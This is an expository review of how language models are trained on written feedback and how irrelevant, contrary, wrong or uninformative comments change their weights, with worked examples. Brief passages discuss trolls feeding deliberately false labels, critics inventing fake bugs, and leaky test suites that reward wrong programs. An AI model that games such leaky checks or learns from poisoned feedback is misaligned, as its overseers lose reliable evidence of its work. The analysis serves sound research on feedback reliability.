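# How language models learn from written feedback that is irrelevant, contrary or wrong

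## How written feedback is used in training, and how it can go wrong

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, to compute a probability for every possible next token. Developers first train the model on a vast body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. In the simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, each example is a prompt with a good answer, and training raises the probability of that answer after that prompt. Someone has to supply these answers for the model to imitate.

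Judging an answer usually takes less work than writing one, so many developers fine-tune on judgements. A judgement can be a score, often just 1 for right and 0 for wrong, or a pairwise preference, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. These signals discard most of what the judge noticed. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two critiques, one of a response that is correct but redundant and the other of a response that is compact but full of typos. Both critiques might be converted to a score of 0.8, which doesn't show which fault the response had.

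*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places written comments between a bare score and a full worked answer. A comment can locate an error, name the requirement that the answer broke or suggest a fix, and it takes much less work to produce than a complete solution. Comments also accumulate without anyone commissioning them, as when users complain to chatbots, compilers print error messages and test suites list the cases that failed. Many open-ended tasks have no clear sign of success, and for these, according to *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers have turned to the comments that users make unprompted. The same paper cites recent work that finds these comments noisy and hard to use. Luo and colleagues likewise describe users' comments as often mixed, emotional or uncertain,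 for example "I'm not sure, maybe try again?"

Training on written feedback predates today's chatbots. In *Dialog-based Language Learning*, Weston (2016) had a small model answer questions about very short stories ("Where is Mary?"). A simulated teacher then replied in different ways, which included a bare "No, that's incorrect", hints such as "No, they are downstairs", and the answer itself. One training method, forward prediction, trained the model to predict the teacher's reply. To predict whether the teacher will say yes or no, the model needs information about which answer is right, so it could learn the task without any score. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) moved forward prediction into live training and reports that it can fail when one kind of reply dominates, because the model can end up predicting the same output whatever the input.

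Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a chatbot that estimated how satisfied its partner was and, when the estimate fell too low, asked what it should have said instead. They trained on the replies without cleaning them. In a sample of 200, 53% were lines the bot could have used word for word, and the rest were suggestions, instructions or lists of options. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022) compared free-text comments from users of an internet-connected chatbot with good/bad ratings and suggested replies.

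These early systems mostly used comments to get better at ranking candidate replies. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) used them to produce new text. The largest GPT-3 models of the time could sometimes rewrite a passage to take account of a comment, but smaller ones almost never could. The team fine-tuned a model on the rewrites, starting from only 100 written comments on summaries of Reddit posts. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to 5,000 comments from paid annotators, whom the team asked to address the single most important shortcoming of each summary.

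### Five routes from a comment to the weights

Training adjusts a model's weights to raise or lower some quantity. A written comment isn't a quantity, so it has to be converted first, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *MulFeRL*. Researchers have found five main ways to do this.

Scheurer's group uses the comment to produce a better answer, then trains the model to imitate that answer. In an example from *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), a function should add up every other element of a list, but the model's program adds up all of them. A person writes that the code sums every element and that slicing the list in steps of two would fix it. A second model takes the task, the faulty program and the comment, and writes a refinement, meaning a new answer produced with the feedback in view. Chen and colleagues then run unit tests as the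 verifier, a program that marks an answer right or wrong. They keep the refinements that pass and fine-tune the original model on the task followed by the refinement, without the comment. Summaries have no unit tests, so in the 2023 study Scheurer and colleagues sampled five refinements of each summary and picked one by asking a language model whether the new text incorporated the feedback. This filter checks only whether a refinement follows the comment and assumes that the comment is correct.

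A second route keeps the comment in the training example, sometimes as the text that the model has to produce. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) showed models a question with an unreliable answer and trained them to write the critique that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had given of that answer. At test time the models only had to answer questions. The hope is that learning to find faults in a solution also teaches a model to produce sound ones. The paper acknowledges that some of GPT-4o's critiques contained errors, and the models trained on those too. Luo and colleagues instead put the comment before the instruction and trained the model to produce the answer that had drawn that comment, whether the answer was good or bad. After training, a user who wants good code includes a favourable comment with the request, and the model writes the kind of code that tends to receive such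 comments. A poor answer does little harm in this method as long as its comment describes it correctly.

Distillation ordinarily means training one model to match the token probabilities of a stronger one. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model in both roles and doesn't require a rewritten answer. The model produces a rollout, which is one answer sampled during training, and the environment returns feedback on it. The model then processes the same rollout again with the feedback in its context, which yields a second set of token probabilities, called the hindsight distribution. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards the hindsight distribution, token by token. In the paper's small example, the prompt asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, the model writes `range(1, n + 1)`,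 and the feedback is "Don't include n." With the feedback in context, the model assigns lower probability to a few tokens where the code includes n, so training mainly changes the probabilities there.

Several groups have since varied this method. Song and colleagues have the model write a whole second answer after reading the comment, then train its first attempt towards or away from that answer, depending on how well the second answer scores. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) also trains the model in its feedback-reading role, so that it extracts more from the comment as training goes on. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) deals with agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, and adds the task of predicting the environment's response, similar to Weston's forward prediction.

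In the fourth route, a comment guides new attempts and a verifier gives the reward. This is reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts more probable. Language models usually use a version called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each problem, the model samples a group of attempts, called rollouts, and the verifier marks each one 1 or 0. Each rollout then receives an advantage, a number that sets how far training should raise or lower its probability. In the simplest form, the advantage is the rollout's mark minus the group's average. If two rollouts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing ones get +0.75 and the others −0.25. If none pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Li and colleagues use comments for these all-failed groups. A feedback provider summarises what went wrong and how to fix it, the model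 samples a new group with that summary in view, and the verifier marks the new rollouts. Training updates the weights only if some rollouts pass in at least one round.

*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses refinements only when no first attempt succeeds. It then mixes a few of them into the original group, so that all the answers share one average reward. The reward comes either from a rule that compares the final answer with the known solution or from the verdict at the end of a model's step-by-step critique. In the second case, a mistaken critique gives the model being trained both bad advice and a wrong reward.

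For answers that a verifier cannot check, developers train a reward model, a separate model that scores or ranks answers. Written comments can help train it. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the reward model writes a critique of two answers and then names the better one. Because there are only two options, it can pick the right one for a bad reason. In one of the paper's examples, it prefers the better account of the French Revolution for its structure and calls both accounts factually correct, although the human critic had found historical errors in the other. The training therefore also rewards overlap between the model's critique and the person's. A false human comment affects the model that writes the answers only indirectly, through the reward model, but any error the reward model learns can distort every score it gives.

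### Four kinds of bad feedback

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns a list of numbers in ascending order. The model writes one whose body is `return sorted(xs)`, which is correct. It might receive any of these four comments in response.

| Kind | Definition | Comment on the sorting function |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Carries no information about how the original task should have been done | "Thanks. Now write a note to my landlord about the heating." |
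| Contrary | Asks for something in conflict with the task, with other feedback or with the model's rules | "Keep the numbers in the order I typed them." |
| Wrong | Makes a false claim about the answer, or prescribes a change that makes it worse | "This breaks on repeated numbers. Call `set()` on the list first." |
| Uninformative | True, but does not say what to change | "This could be better." |

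The landlord message is fine as a message, and it becomes bad feedback only when a training pipeline treats whatever the user types next as a comment on the previous answer.

The advice about `set()` is more dangerous because it looks like good feedback. It names a fault and prescribes a fix, as the comment about slicing did in the example from Chen and colleagues. But `sorted` already handles repeats correctly, and `set()` deletes them, so the list 3, 1, 3 would come back as 1, 3. Distinguishing this comment from a helpful one requires knowledge of Python or a test with a repeated number.

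Some users give wrong feedback on purpose. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) distinguishes trolls who mark unsafe messages as safe, trolls who do the reverse, and lazy trolls who label at random. These users give labels rather than written comments, but the same distinction applies to comments. Comments that are all false in the same direction teach the model a specific error, while random ones mostly add noise.

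Whether feedback is uninformative depends on the answer as well as the wording. "This is incorrect" is uninformative when a program fails, because it is true but gives no direction. The same words are wrong feedback on the sorting function above. Researchers sometimes use such messages deliberately to find out how much of a gain comes from the content of a critique. One of the three critique types that Zhang and colleagues test reads "The generated solution is incorrect." In one comparison, *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) replaces its detailed critiques with "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo it."

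Contrary feedback is the hardest of the four to judge, because the person giving it may be sincere. Someone who wants the numbers left in their original order has changed the task, perhaps after seeing the result. "Don't include n" is a borderline case. The prompt asked for all numbers from 1 to n, and on the ordinary reading the model's first answer was right. The user may be clarifying the original request or changing it, and we can't tell which from the text.

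### Following a comment and retaining its effect

The model may respond to the user who recommends `set()` by rewriting the function, or it may explain that `sorted` already handles repeats. Following concerns this behaviour, while the comment is in view. Neither response changes the model's weights, so the next person who asks for a sorting function starts from the same model. If a developer later trains on the conversation, the weights do change, and retaining concerns what stays in them once the comment is gone. A stranger might then ask for a sorting function without mentioning repeats or sets, and whether that stranger's program drops repeated numbers is a separate question from whether the first user's did.

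*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), bases its classification on much the same distinction. A remark such as "Step 3 has an error" can redirect a single piece of reasoning and leave the model unchanged, or it can be used in training and affect every later conversation. Even good feedback can improve the answer that follows it without doing much for the model's unaided answers. Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, with a comment in between, improved the second attempt but did little for the first. The model had become better at using comments but had barely improved at the task itself. They care about the first attempt because in most real use nobody has commented yet.

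How much a model has to follow a comment in order to retain it depends on the training method. In self-distillation, a comment that does not change the model's predictions while it is in context teaches the model nothing, because the predictions with and without the comment are the same and there is no difference to train on. A model trained to write critiques does not have to follow them, so it can learn a false claim about `sorted` without changing any code. With guided retries, a model may follow a bad comment faithfully, fail the tests and receive no credit for the attempt.

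Similar methods also differ in whether the feedback is in the context during the update. Zhang and colleagues raise the probability of a successful refinement given the question alone, which directly trains the model's first attempt without feedback. When a regenerated group has both passes and failures, Li and colleagues compute the update with the feedback still in the context, so any gain on attempts without feedback depends on transfer from attempts with it.

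Whether a developer should want the model to follow or retain feedback also depends on the comment. The model should follow and retain the slicing advice, but it should do neither with the advice about `set()`. The request to keep the typed order is reasonable to follow for the person who made it, but bad to retain for everyone else who asks for a sort.

Training can also change how readily a model follows feedback. Tayal and colleagues warn that models fine-tuned with critiques in their input may learn to follow critiques indiscriminately, including incorrect ones. Such a model might still sort every list correctly when asked, so a test of its first answers would miss the damage, which would appear only when a user offered a bad correction.

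## What the training objectives predict when feedback is bad

Each of these methods raises or lowers a specific quantity, so we can derive how a bad comment should change the weights. Three cases need little more than algebra: imitating refinements, self-distillation, and guided attempts graded by a verifier. These predictions assume idealized models, and real training can differ from them.

### Imitation learning from language feedback

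Scheurer's group calls its method imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). Each round has the three steps described earlier: (1) writing refinements from the comment, (2) picking one with a scoring function, and (3) fine-tuning on it without the comment.

Scheurer and colleagues show that this procedure can count as Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior belief and uses evidence to arrive at a posterior one. The prior is the model at the start of the round, and the posterior is a distribution over answers that leans towards good ones. Nobody can sample from the ideal posterior directly, so ILF samples from an approximation, q. Write c for the task, x₀ for the first answer, f for the comment and x₁ for the refinement. Then, summing over all possible first answers and comments,

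q(x₁ | c) ∝ Σ p(x₀ | c) · p(f | c, x₀) · p(x₁ | c, x₀, f) · exp(R(c, x₀, f, x₁) / β)

The first three factors are the probabilities that the model writes x₀, that a person replies with f, and that the model then writes x₁. The last factor gives more weight to refinements with a high score R. As the constant β approaches zero, only the top-scoring refinement counts, which is step 2. Step 3 fine-tunes the model on that refinement, and the next round starts from the new model.

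R stands for quality in the theory, but in the experiments it is the probability, according to a language-model judge, that the refinement incorporates the comment. Scheurer and colleagues justify this substitution by writing, "We can assume that the feedback f is informative and high-quality." They make much the same assumption about the human feedback to justify weighting all training examples equally, although strictly each example's weight should correct for refinements that the sampling produces too often.

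When a comment is false, both steps favor incorrect programs. Advice to call `set()` makes the model write programs that call `set()`, and the scoring function then gives the highest scores to the drafts that follow the advice most plainly, even though following it is a sign of error.

Suppose developers collect 1,000 comments, 200 of them wrong. Suppose the chosen refinement follows a wrong comment 80% of the time, and doing so always makes the answer wrong. Then 200 × 0.8 = 160 of the training targets are wrong. A perfect verifier between steps 2 and 3 would remove all 160.

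The effect of the selection step depends on how well the judge detects compliance. In Scheurer and colleagues' summarization study, a refinement picked at random incorporated the annotator's most important point 49.6% of the time, and the best of five by compliance score did so 57.4% of the time. If refinements followed 200 false comments at the same rates, selection would raise the number of wrong targets from 99 to 115. A perfect judge choosing among five independent drafts would find a compliant one about 97% of the time, which would produce more than 190 wrong targets. A better judge of compliance therefore increases both the benefit of correct comments and the harm from false ones.

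The results might be somewhat different for false comments. The model addressed the annotator's main point 30.8% of the time even when it revised the summary without seeing the comment, presumably because it could find many real faults by itself. When a comment is false, the model has no such independent reason to make the requested change, because the answer doesn't need it.

Irrelevant comments can also do harm under ILF. A model that ignores the message about the landlord still writes a second draft, and ILF trains on it. That may help, since human evaluators preferred summaries revised without feedback to the first versions 59.4% of the time. But if one of the five drafts is a letter to the landlord, the scoring function may well choose it, because the letter incorporates the message better than any sorting function does. The model then learns to answer a request for a sorting function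 with a letter. The contrary comment, to keep the numbers in their typed order, leads to a function that returns the list unchanged, which becomes the training target for every request to sort.

For code, Chen and colleagues test both the first answers and the refinements. They collect comments only on programs that fail, so a false complaint about a correct `sorted` would never enter the data. Their version of the formula gives zero probability to any refinement that fails the tests. Their summarization experiments have neither safeguard. The researchers assume there that every first summary can be improved, so an annotator who must name the main shortcoming of a good summary may have to invent one.

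### Self-distillation policy optimization

Hübotter and colleagues call their method self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). They call the model without the comment the student and the model with it the teacher. SDPO measures the distance between them with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q, KL(p ‖ q) is the average of log p − log q over tokens drawn from p, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The loss adds up this distance over every position t in the answer that the student wrote:

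loss = Σₜ KL( p(· | prompt, answer before t) ‖ p(· | prompt, comment, answer before t) )

Training treats the second distribution as fixed during each update. Otherwise it could reduce the loss by teaching the teacher to ignore the comment.

The gradient of this loss has the same form as in reinforcement learning, with a separate advantage for each token:

advantage = log p(token | prompt, comment) − log p(token | prompt)

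Both probabilities also depend on the answer so far, so SDPO's advantage can differ from token to token, whereas GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. The SDPO formula has no term for whether the comment is true. Hübotter and colleagues show that SDPO is equivalent to maximizing a reward equal to the teacher's log-probability, plus a bonus for varied answers. A false comment that changes the teacher's predictions therefore changes the reward.

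A comment that doesn't change the model's predictions gives an advantage of zero. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applies SDPO to chat logs, using the user's next message as the comment. In one example, a user asks for an email to a teammate and then types "What is 27*4?", and the advantages are close to zero throughout the email. The paper also reports occasional weakly positive advantages after a change of subject, mostly on tokens the model had been unsure about. So a user who overlooks a mistake and moves on may slightly reinforce it.

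Irrelevant text can make a model do worse, though. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gave a small model the opening parts of its own failed solutions and measured how often it still reached the right answer. The model succeeded in 37% of cases unaided, 77% when shown a correct reference solution, and 32% when shown an unrelated solution.

Suppose the model chooses between `sorted(xs)` and `sorted(set(xs))` and gives the right option a probability of 0.7. If a false comment lowers this to 0.2, the right option's advantage is log 0.2 − log 0.7 = −1.25, using natural logarithms. The wrong option rises from 0.3 to 0.8, so its advantage is +0.98. A true comment that raised the right option to 0.95 would give it an advantage of +0.31 and the wrong option −1.79. The gap between the two advantages is what changes the model's preference. It is 2.23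 in favour of the wrong option after the false comment and 2.10 in favour of the right option after the true comment, so one false comment that the model accepts roughly cancels one true comment.

Models seem to accept a comment because of the explanation in it. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) measured how critiques shift the teacher's probabilities on a faulty passage. Critiques that quoted the passage and gave a reason shifted them by −0.79 on the paper's scale, while critiques that only quoted it shifted them by +0.21. A comment that points at a line without saying what is wrong with it may therefore make the line slightly more likely. The comment about `set()` gives a reason, as the critiques that worked did, but the reason is false.

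The wording around the comment may matter too. Hübotter and colleagues tell the teacher that the feedback comes from an "unsuccessful earlier attempt". They include the feedback only when the attempt has failed, so the description is accurate. A developer who reused the template for users' comments would tell the model that every complaint is justified.

### A mixture of right and wrong comments

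Real feedback mixes true and false comments, and SDPO settles on a compromise between them. Let w be the share of wrong comments, and suppose that the teacher's weights stay fixed. The student then minimizes

(1 − w) · KL(student ‖ teacher after a right comment) + w · KL(student ‖ teacher after a wrong comment)

Each term contains the logarithm of the teacher's probability, so averaging the terms averages these logarithms, which gives the logarithm of a geometric mean. The best student is therefore the weighted geometric mean of the two teacher distributions, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li et al., 2026) proves this for any number of teachers.

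With only two possible answers, this result means that the student's log-odds are the weighted average of the teacher's log-odds after right and wrong comments. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when p is one half. Suppose right comments bring the probability of the right answer to 0.95, or 2.94 in log-odds, and wrong comments bring it to 0.2, or −1.39. If 30% of the comments are wrong, the average is 0.7 × 2.94 − 0.3 × 1.39 = 1.65, which is a probability of about 0.84. The average reaches zero when the share of wrong comments is w = 2.94 / (2.94 + 1.39), so the probability of the right answer falls below one half when more than about 68% of the comments are wrong.

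These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on how firmly the model accepts the wrong comments. The table also shows the case in which a wrong comment leaves the right answer with a probability of 0.001. It compares SDPO's objective, the reverse KL, with the forward KL, which swaps the two distributions and corresponds to training on text the teacher writes. The forward KL leads to the arithmetic average.

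| Wrong comments | Reverse KL, wrong comments give 0.2 | Forward KL, wrong comments give 0.2 | Reverse KL, wrong comments give 0.001 | Forward KL, wrong comments give 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 70% | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.29 |

When wrong comments are only mildly persuasive, the reverse KL keeps more of what the right comments taught than the arithmetic average does. When they convince the model almost completely, it keeps much less, and the probability of the right answer can fall to one half with only 30% of the comments wrong. Di and colleagues prove the general version. In their example, a teacher with 90% of the weight gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, and a misleading teacher has the other 10%. If the misleading teacher gives the right answer a small enough probability,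 the reverse-KL result can be arbitrarily close to zero, but the arithmetic average can't fall below 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89.

The student has to answer before any comment arrives, so it cannot match the teacher after both kinds of comment. *Overcoming Scaling Limits* and *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) both prove that training with the forward KL always leaves some loss, equal to the information the comment carries about the next token. *Overcoming Scaling Limits* predicts that distillation can therefore make the student less certain. *Self-Distilled RLVR* argues that the remaining loss also disturbs training, and that this disturbance is why information only the teacher had can leak into the student's answers.

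The calculation's most important assumption is that errors are independent, meaning that every question draws the same mixture of right and wrong comments. If 30% of the comments are wrong overall, but they all fall on 30 questions out of 100, the target is 0.95 on the other 70 questions and 0.2 on those 30, where the model comes to prefer the wrong answer. With independent errors, it would prefer the right answer on all 100. Real errors often cluster, as when many users share a misconception or an automatic critic makes the same mistake on every problem of one type. Independence also helps only if the model sees many comments on the same question, or on questions similar enough for the lessons to carry over, because otherwise there are no correct comments to offset a false one on an unusual question.

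The fixed teacher is also a simplification, but a plausible one. Hübotter and colleagues tried SDPO on programming problems and reached 48.8% accuracy with a frozen teacher, against 50.6% with a teacher that could change a little. When the teacher followed the student completely, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. With a teacher like that, the model never settles at a compromise if every right comment adds 2.10 to the current log-odds and every wrong one subtracts 2.23. The right answer's probability rises towards one if fewer than about 48% of the comments are wrong, and falls towards zero if more are.

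The mixture so far contains no irrelevant comments, but with a frozen teacher these also affect the student. An irrelevant comment that doesn't change the teacher's prediction leaves it at the original model's 0.7, and training pulls the student back towards that value. If half of all comments are irrelevant and 30% of the rest are wrong, the target drops from 0.84 to about 0.78.

Finally, the example involves a single choice, whereas real answers run to hundreds of tokens. Di and colleagues show that longer answers can make the problem worse when the reverse KL is applied to whole answers. They combine an expert with a second teacher that spreads its probability evenly and has 10% of the weight. The expert gives the right first token a probability of 99%, and its predictions are much more concentrated after that token than after the wrong one. The geometric mean of the two teachers gives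 extra weight to openings with many possible continuations. As a result, the right first token's probability falls from about 0.98 for a one-token answer to about 0.85 for a forty-token answer, although the expert's probability for that token stays the same. SDPO's usual gradient works token by token and leaves out this effect of later tokens on earlier ones, so the result may not carry over directly.

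### The claim that SDPO maximizes the user's hidden reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a more hopeful account of SDPO on chat logs. They suppose that each user has a hidden reward, a number for how much the user values an answer, and they give conditions under which SDPO implicitly maximizes it. Their proposition states that the advantage of a whole answer, averaged over the messages the user might send next, equals the hidden reward minus a normalization term. It needs two main assumptions, both of which they call idealized:

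- The user is "Boltzmann-rational". The probability of each possible next message is proportional to how common the message is in general, multiplied by the exponential of the reward it brings the user.
- The hindsight distribution is a Bayesian posterior. The probability of an answer, given the prompt and the next message, is proportional to its original probability multiplied by the probability that this message would follow it.

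Taken literally, the second assumption fails even for good feedback. In one of the paper's examples, the model drafts an informal email and the user replies "Rewrite in a formal, professional tone". Under the assumption, this reply is evidence about which draft came before it. The reply is much more likely after an informal draft than a formal one, so a true posterior would make the informal words more probable. The actual model treated the reply as an instruction and made words like "Hey" much less probable, which is why SDPO is useful at all.

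The normalization term is another difficulty because it varies from answer to answer. Under the two assumptions, an answer's average advantage equals the KL divergence between the distribution of messages that follow that answer and the distribution of messages that follow the prompt in general. This divergence can't be negative, and it is large whenever an answer draws distinctive reactions, including complaints. Raising an answer's reward by the same amount for every reply leaves its advantage unchanged. The proposition therefore doesn't guarantee that a better answer gets a higher advantage.

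Even as a rough guide, the proposition covers some kinds of bad feedback better than others. An irrelevant message is equally likely after any answer, so the predicted advantage is zero, as in the email example with the multiplication. The proposition still holds in this case, but the message provides no information about the reward. "This could be better" fits almost any answer, so it should also have little effect.

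A rational user can give contrary feedback. The person who wants the numbers in the order they were typed may actually prefer them that way, and SDPO would then increase this person's reward while making the model worse for everyone else who asks for a sort. When many users train one model, there is no single hidden reward to maximize.

Wrong feedback violates the first assumption. The user who recommends `set()` wants a working function but asks for a change that breaks it. The assumption would hold if we defined the reward as whatever the user currently believes is good, but SDPO would then maximize a reward based on a mistaken belief. A troll satisfies the assumption, as a rational user, but has a reward that nobody else shares. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". Hübotter and colleagues warn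 that a model may be unable to learn from misleading feedback, but the advantage formula predicts a worse outcome, that the model learns the error.

### Learning with a verifier

In guided retries, if the tests for the sorting function include a list with a repeated number, every program that calls `set()` fails. A bad comment then wastes samples but can't make a wrong answer count as a success. If a good hint gives each rollout a 20% chance of passing, a group of eight contains at least one success 83% of the time. If a misleading hint cuts that chance to 1%, only 8% of groups contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the rest.

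Some of these methods compute the update with the comment still in the context, and with them a wrong comment can be useful. If the model ignores the advice about `set()` in two rollouts out of eight and those two pass, GRPO favours them over the six that follow it, so training makes the model less likely to follow that kind of comment. This works only if the model ignores the comment in at least one rollout.

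A verifier can also limit the damage in self-distillation. Hübotter and colleagues tried a blend that weights the GRPO advantage by 0.9 and the SDPO advantage by 0.1. If two of eight answers pass the verifier, each of the two has a GRPO advantage of +0.75. If a false comment then gives one of these right answers an SDPO advantage of −1.25, its blended advantage is still +0.55. In their experiments, which used accurate feedback from a coding environment, the blend helped the smallest model and slightly hurt larger ones.

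A verifier protects only the task it checks. For example, it rejects a program that keeps numbers in the order they were typed, even if the user has sincerely changed the request to ask for that, so a model trained this way can't learn the new preference. Tasks that no one can write a test for, such as writing summaries, don't have this protection.

Verifiers also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes them with a false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and a false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. A wrong answer gets an average mark equal to the false-positive rate, and a right answer gets one minus the false-negative rate. The difference between these average marks, J, is one minus the sum of the two error rates. GRPO subtracts the group's average mark, so if the errors depend only on whether an answer is right,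 on average they multiply the training signal by J. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the signal falls to 70% of its strength but still favors right answers.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) follows these dynamics through training in a model where answers are either good or bad. The share of bad answers shrinks towards zero if J is positive, drifts if J is zero, and grows until it takes over if J is negative. Training would therefore become harmful only if the verifier accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. Errors do not cancel in this way in filtered imitation. A filter that accepts 5% of wrong answers would let through 8 of the 160 wrong refinements in the earlier example, and the language model would imitate all eight.

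Experiments broadly indicate that moderate errors do little harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on coding tasks with both error rates set deliberately. The best average test score in a run was 0.892 with both rates at 5%, 0.869 with both at 30%, and 0.781 with both at 50%, where J is zero and the marks carry no information about correctness. Each setting used a single random seed, and taking the best score of a run favors the noisy runs, so the small differences mean little.

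The reassuring result assumes that the verifier's errors are unrelated to the kind of mistake, and a comment can break that assumption. Suppose the tests for the sorting function contain no repeated numbers. Every program that calls `set()` then passes, however low the verifier's average error rate is. A wrong comment that recommends `set()` leads the model to write more programs with the error these tests miss. If the update reinforces the accepted programs given the question alone, the model learns to make the error even without the comment.

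*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found a similar contrast between the average and the details in real test suites that accept some wrong programs. Its predictions came from the theory of J, and in three model families the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted did not grow during training. Yet in one run, close to half of the reward given to wrong programs went to those with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that the researchers could identify in advance by analysing the code. *Checking the Checkers* points out that even a perfect answer checker can miss bad reasoning. If the aim is sound reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is also a false positive. A wrong comment about one step of a calculation could therefore survive in a trace whose final number is correct.

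## How accurate critics, tools and annotators are

The worked examples above assumed that 20% or 30% of comments were wrong. Several groups have measured the actual error rate by checking the feedback before any model trains on it.

Such audits can measure precision, the share of a critic's claims that are true, or recall, the share of errors that the critic finds. If a solution contains four errors and a critic correctly points out one and makes no other claims, its precision is 100% and its recall is 25%. A critic with low precision gives wrong feedback, and one with low recall misses errors that can then easily remain in the refinement.

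### Model critics

In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model criticised its own responses according to written principles about harm and then revised them, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the revisions. They read samples from a model with 52 billion parameters and found that its critiques "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms". The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original responses. But with large models, revisions scored about the same without the critique step, so the inaccurate critiques may have done little damage because critiques had little effect. *Model-driven feedback could amplify alignment failures*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the finding about inaccurate criticisms and warns that such errors might do more harm in future systems.

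McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied the faults that critics invent more systematically in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to criticise Python code written by ChatGPT. For much of the data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one, so that raters had at least one real fault to look for. The raters compared critiques without knowing who had written them, and marked whether each contained a nitpick or a "fake problem".

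Models produced far more of both than human reviewers did. CriticGPT had a lower rate than ordinary ChatGPT, but the rate was "still quite high", according to the paper. In one sample, CriticGPT correctly objected to an insecure file-path check that a directory with a similar name could get past. It then criticized the program for opening the file only for reading, although the task did not mention writing.

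Raters nevertheless preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring bugs. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance between real and invented bugs by favouring longer or shorter critiques, but they did not know which balance would train the best model, and testing each one would have cost too much. The best balance probably depends on the training method, since an invented bug does less harm when a verifier grades every retry than when a model learns by imitation without tests.

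The counts of fake problems and nitpicks are uncertain because raters agreed much less on questions such as whether a critique contained a nitpick than on whether it had caught the known bug. In a stricter test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs for a hard competition problem was correct, and critiques did not help them significantly.

### A teacher that follows errors it can recognise

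*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2026, compares two kinds of feedback from the same model. On-policy distillation works like SDPO, except that the teacher is a separate, stronger model and has no comment in its context. The teacher's token probabilities are a useful target only if it can reach the right answer from the student's unfinished solution.

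To test this, the researchers had a student model with 1.7 billion parameters solve 900 maths problems, then randomly picked 150 correct and 150 incorrect solutions. They cut each solution at eight points, from the beginning to about seven-eighths of the way through, and had a teacher model with 4 billion parameters complete it 16 times from each cut. Of the incorrect solutions, 85 were for problems that the teacher solved at least half the time from scratch. On these, the teacher's accuracy fell from 82% at the beginning to 29% at the last cut. The share of its completions that ended in the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%, and these made up about half of its failures at the last cut. On the correct solutions, its accuracy never fell below 93%, so the length of the text alone does not explain the decline.

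The researchers then asked the teacher to list the errors in the same unfinished solutions, without showing it the right answer. A third model, Qwen3-8B, was given the right answer and checked each listed error. It judged between 73% and 81% of them valid, and the share hardly depended on how well the teacher could continue the solutions. It was 73% where the teacher succeeded less than a fifth of the time and 74% where it succeeded at least four-fifths of the time. The pattern was similar when the researchers repeated the test with a smaller student.

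| | Student with 1.7 billion parameters | Student with 0.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions to problems the teacher usually solved | 85 | 106 |
| Teacher's accuracy when continuing, from start to last cut | 0.82 to 0.29 | 0.89 to 0.38 |
| Completions ending in the student's wrong answer | 1% to 35% | 0% to 15% |
| Listed errors that the judge found valid | 73–81% | 77–84% |

The last row measures precision. The judge saw only the errors that the teacher had listed, so errors the teacher overlooked had no effect on the percentage. The prompt told the teacher not to guess and to report nothing if every step looked correct, so the teacher may have missed many errors.

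The definition of a valid error was generous, since it included steps that only repeated an earlier wrong result. The labels also covered only the step, not the advice, so the teacher could correctly identify a bad step and still suggest a bad fix. The judge belongs to the same Qwen family as the teacher and may share some of its blind spots. The paper acknowledges that human annotators might sometimes disagree with the judge.

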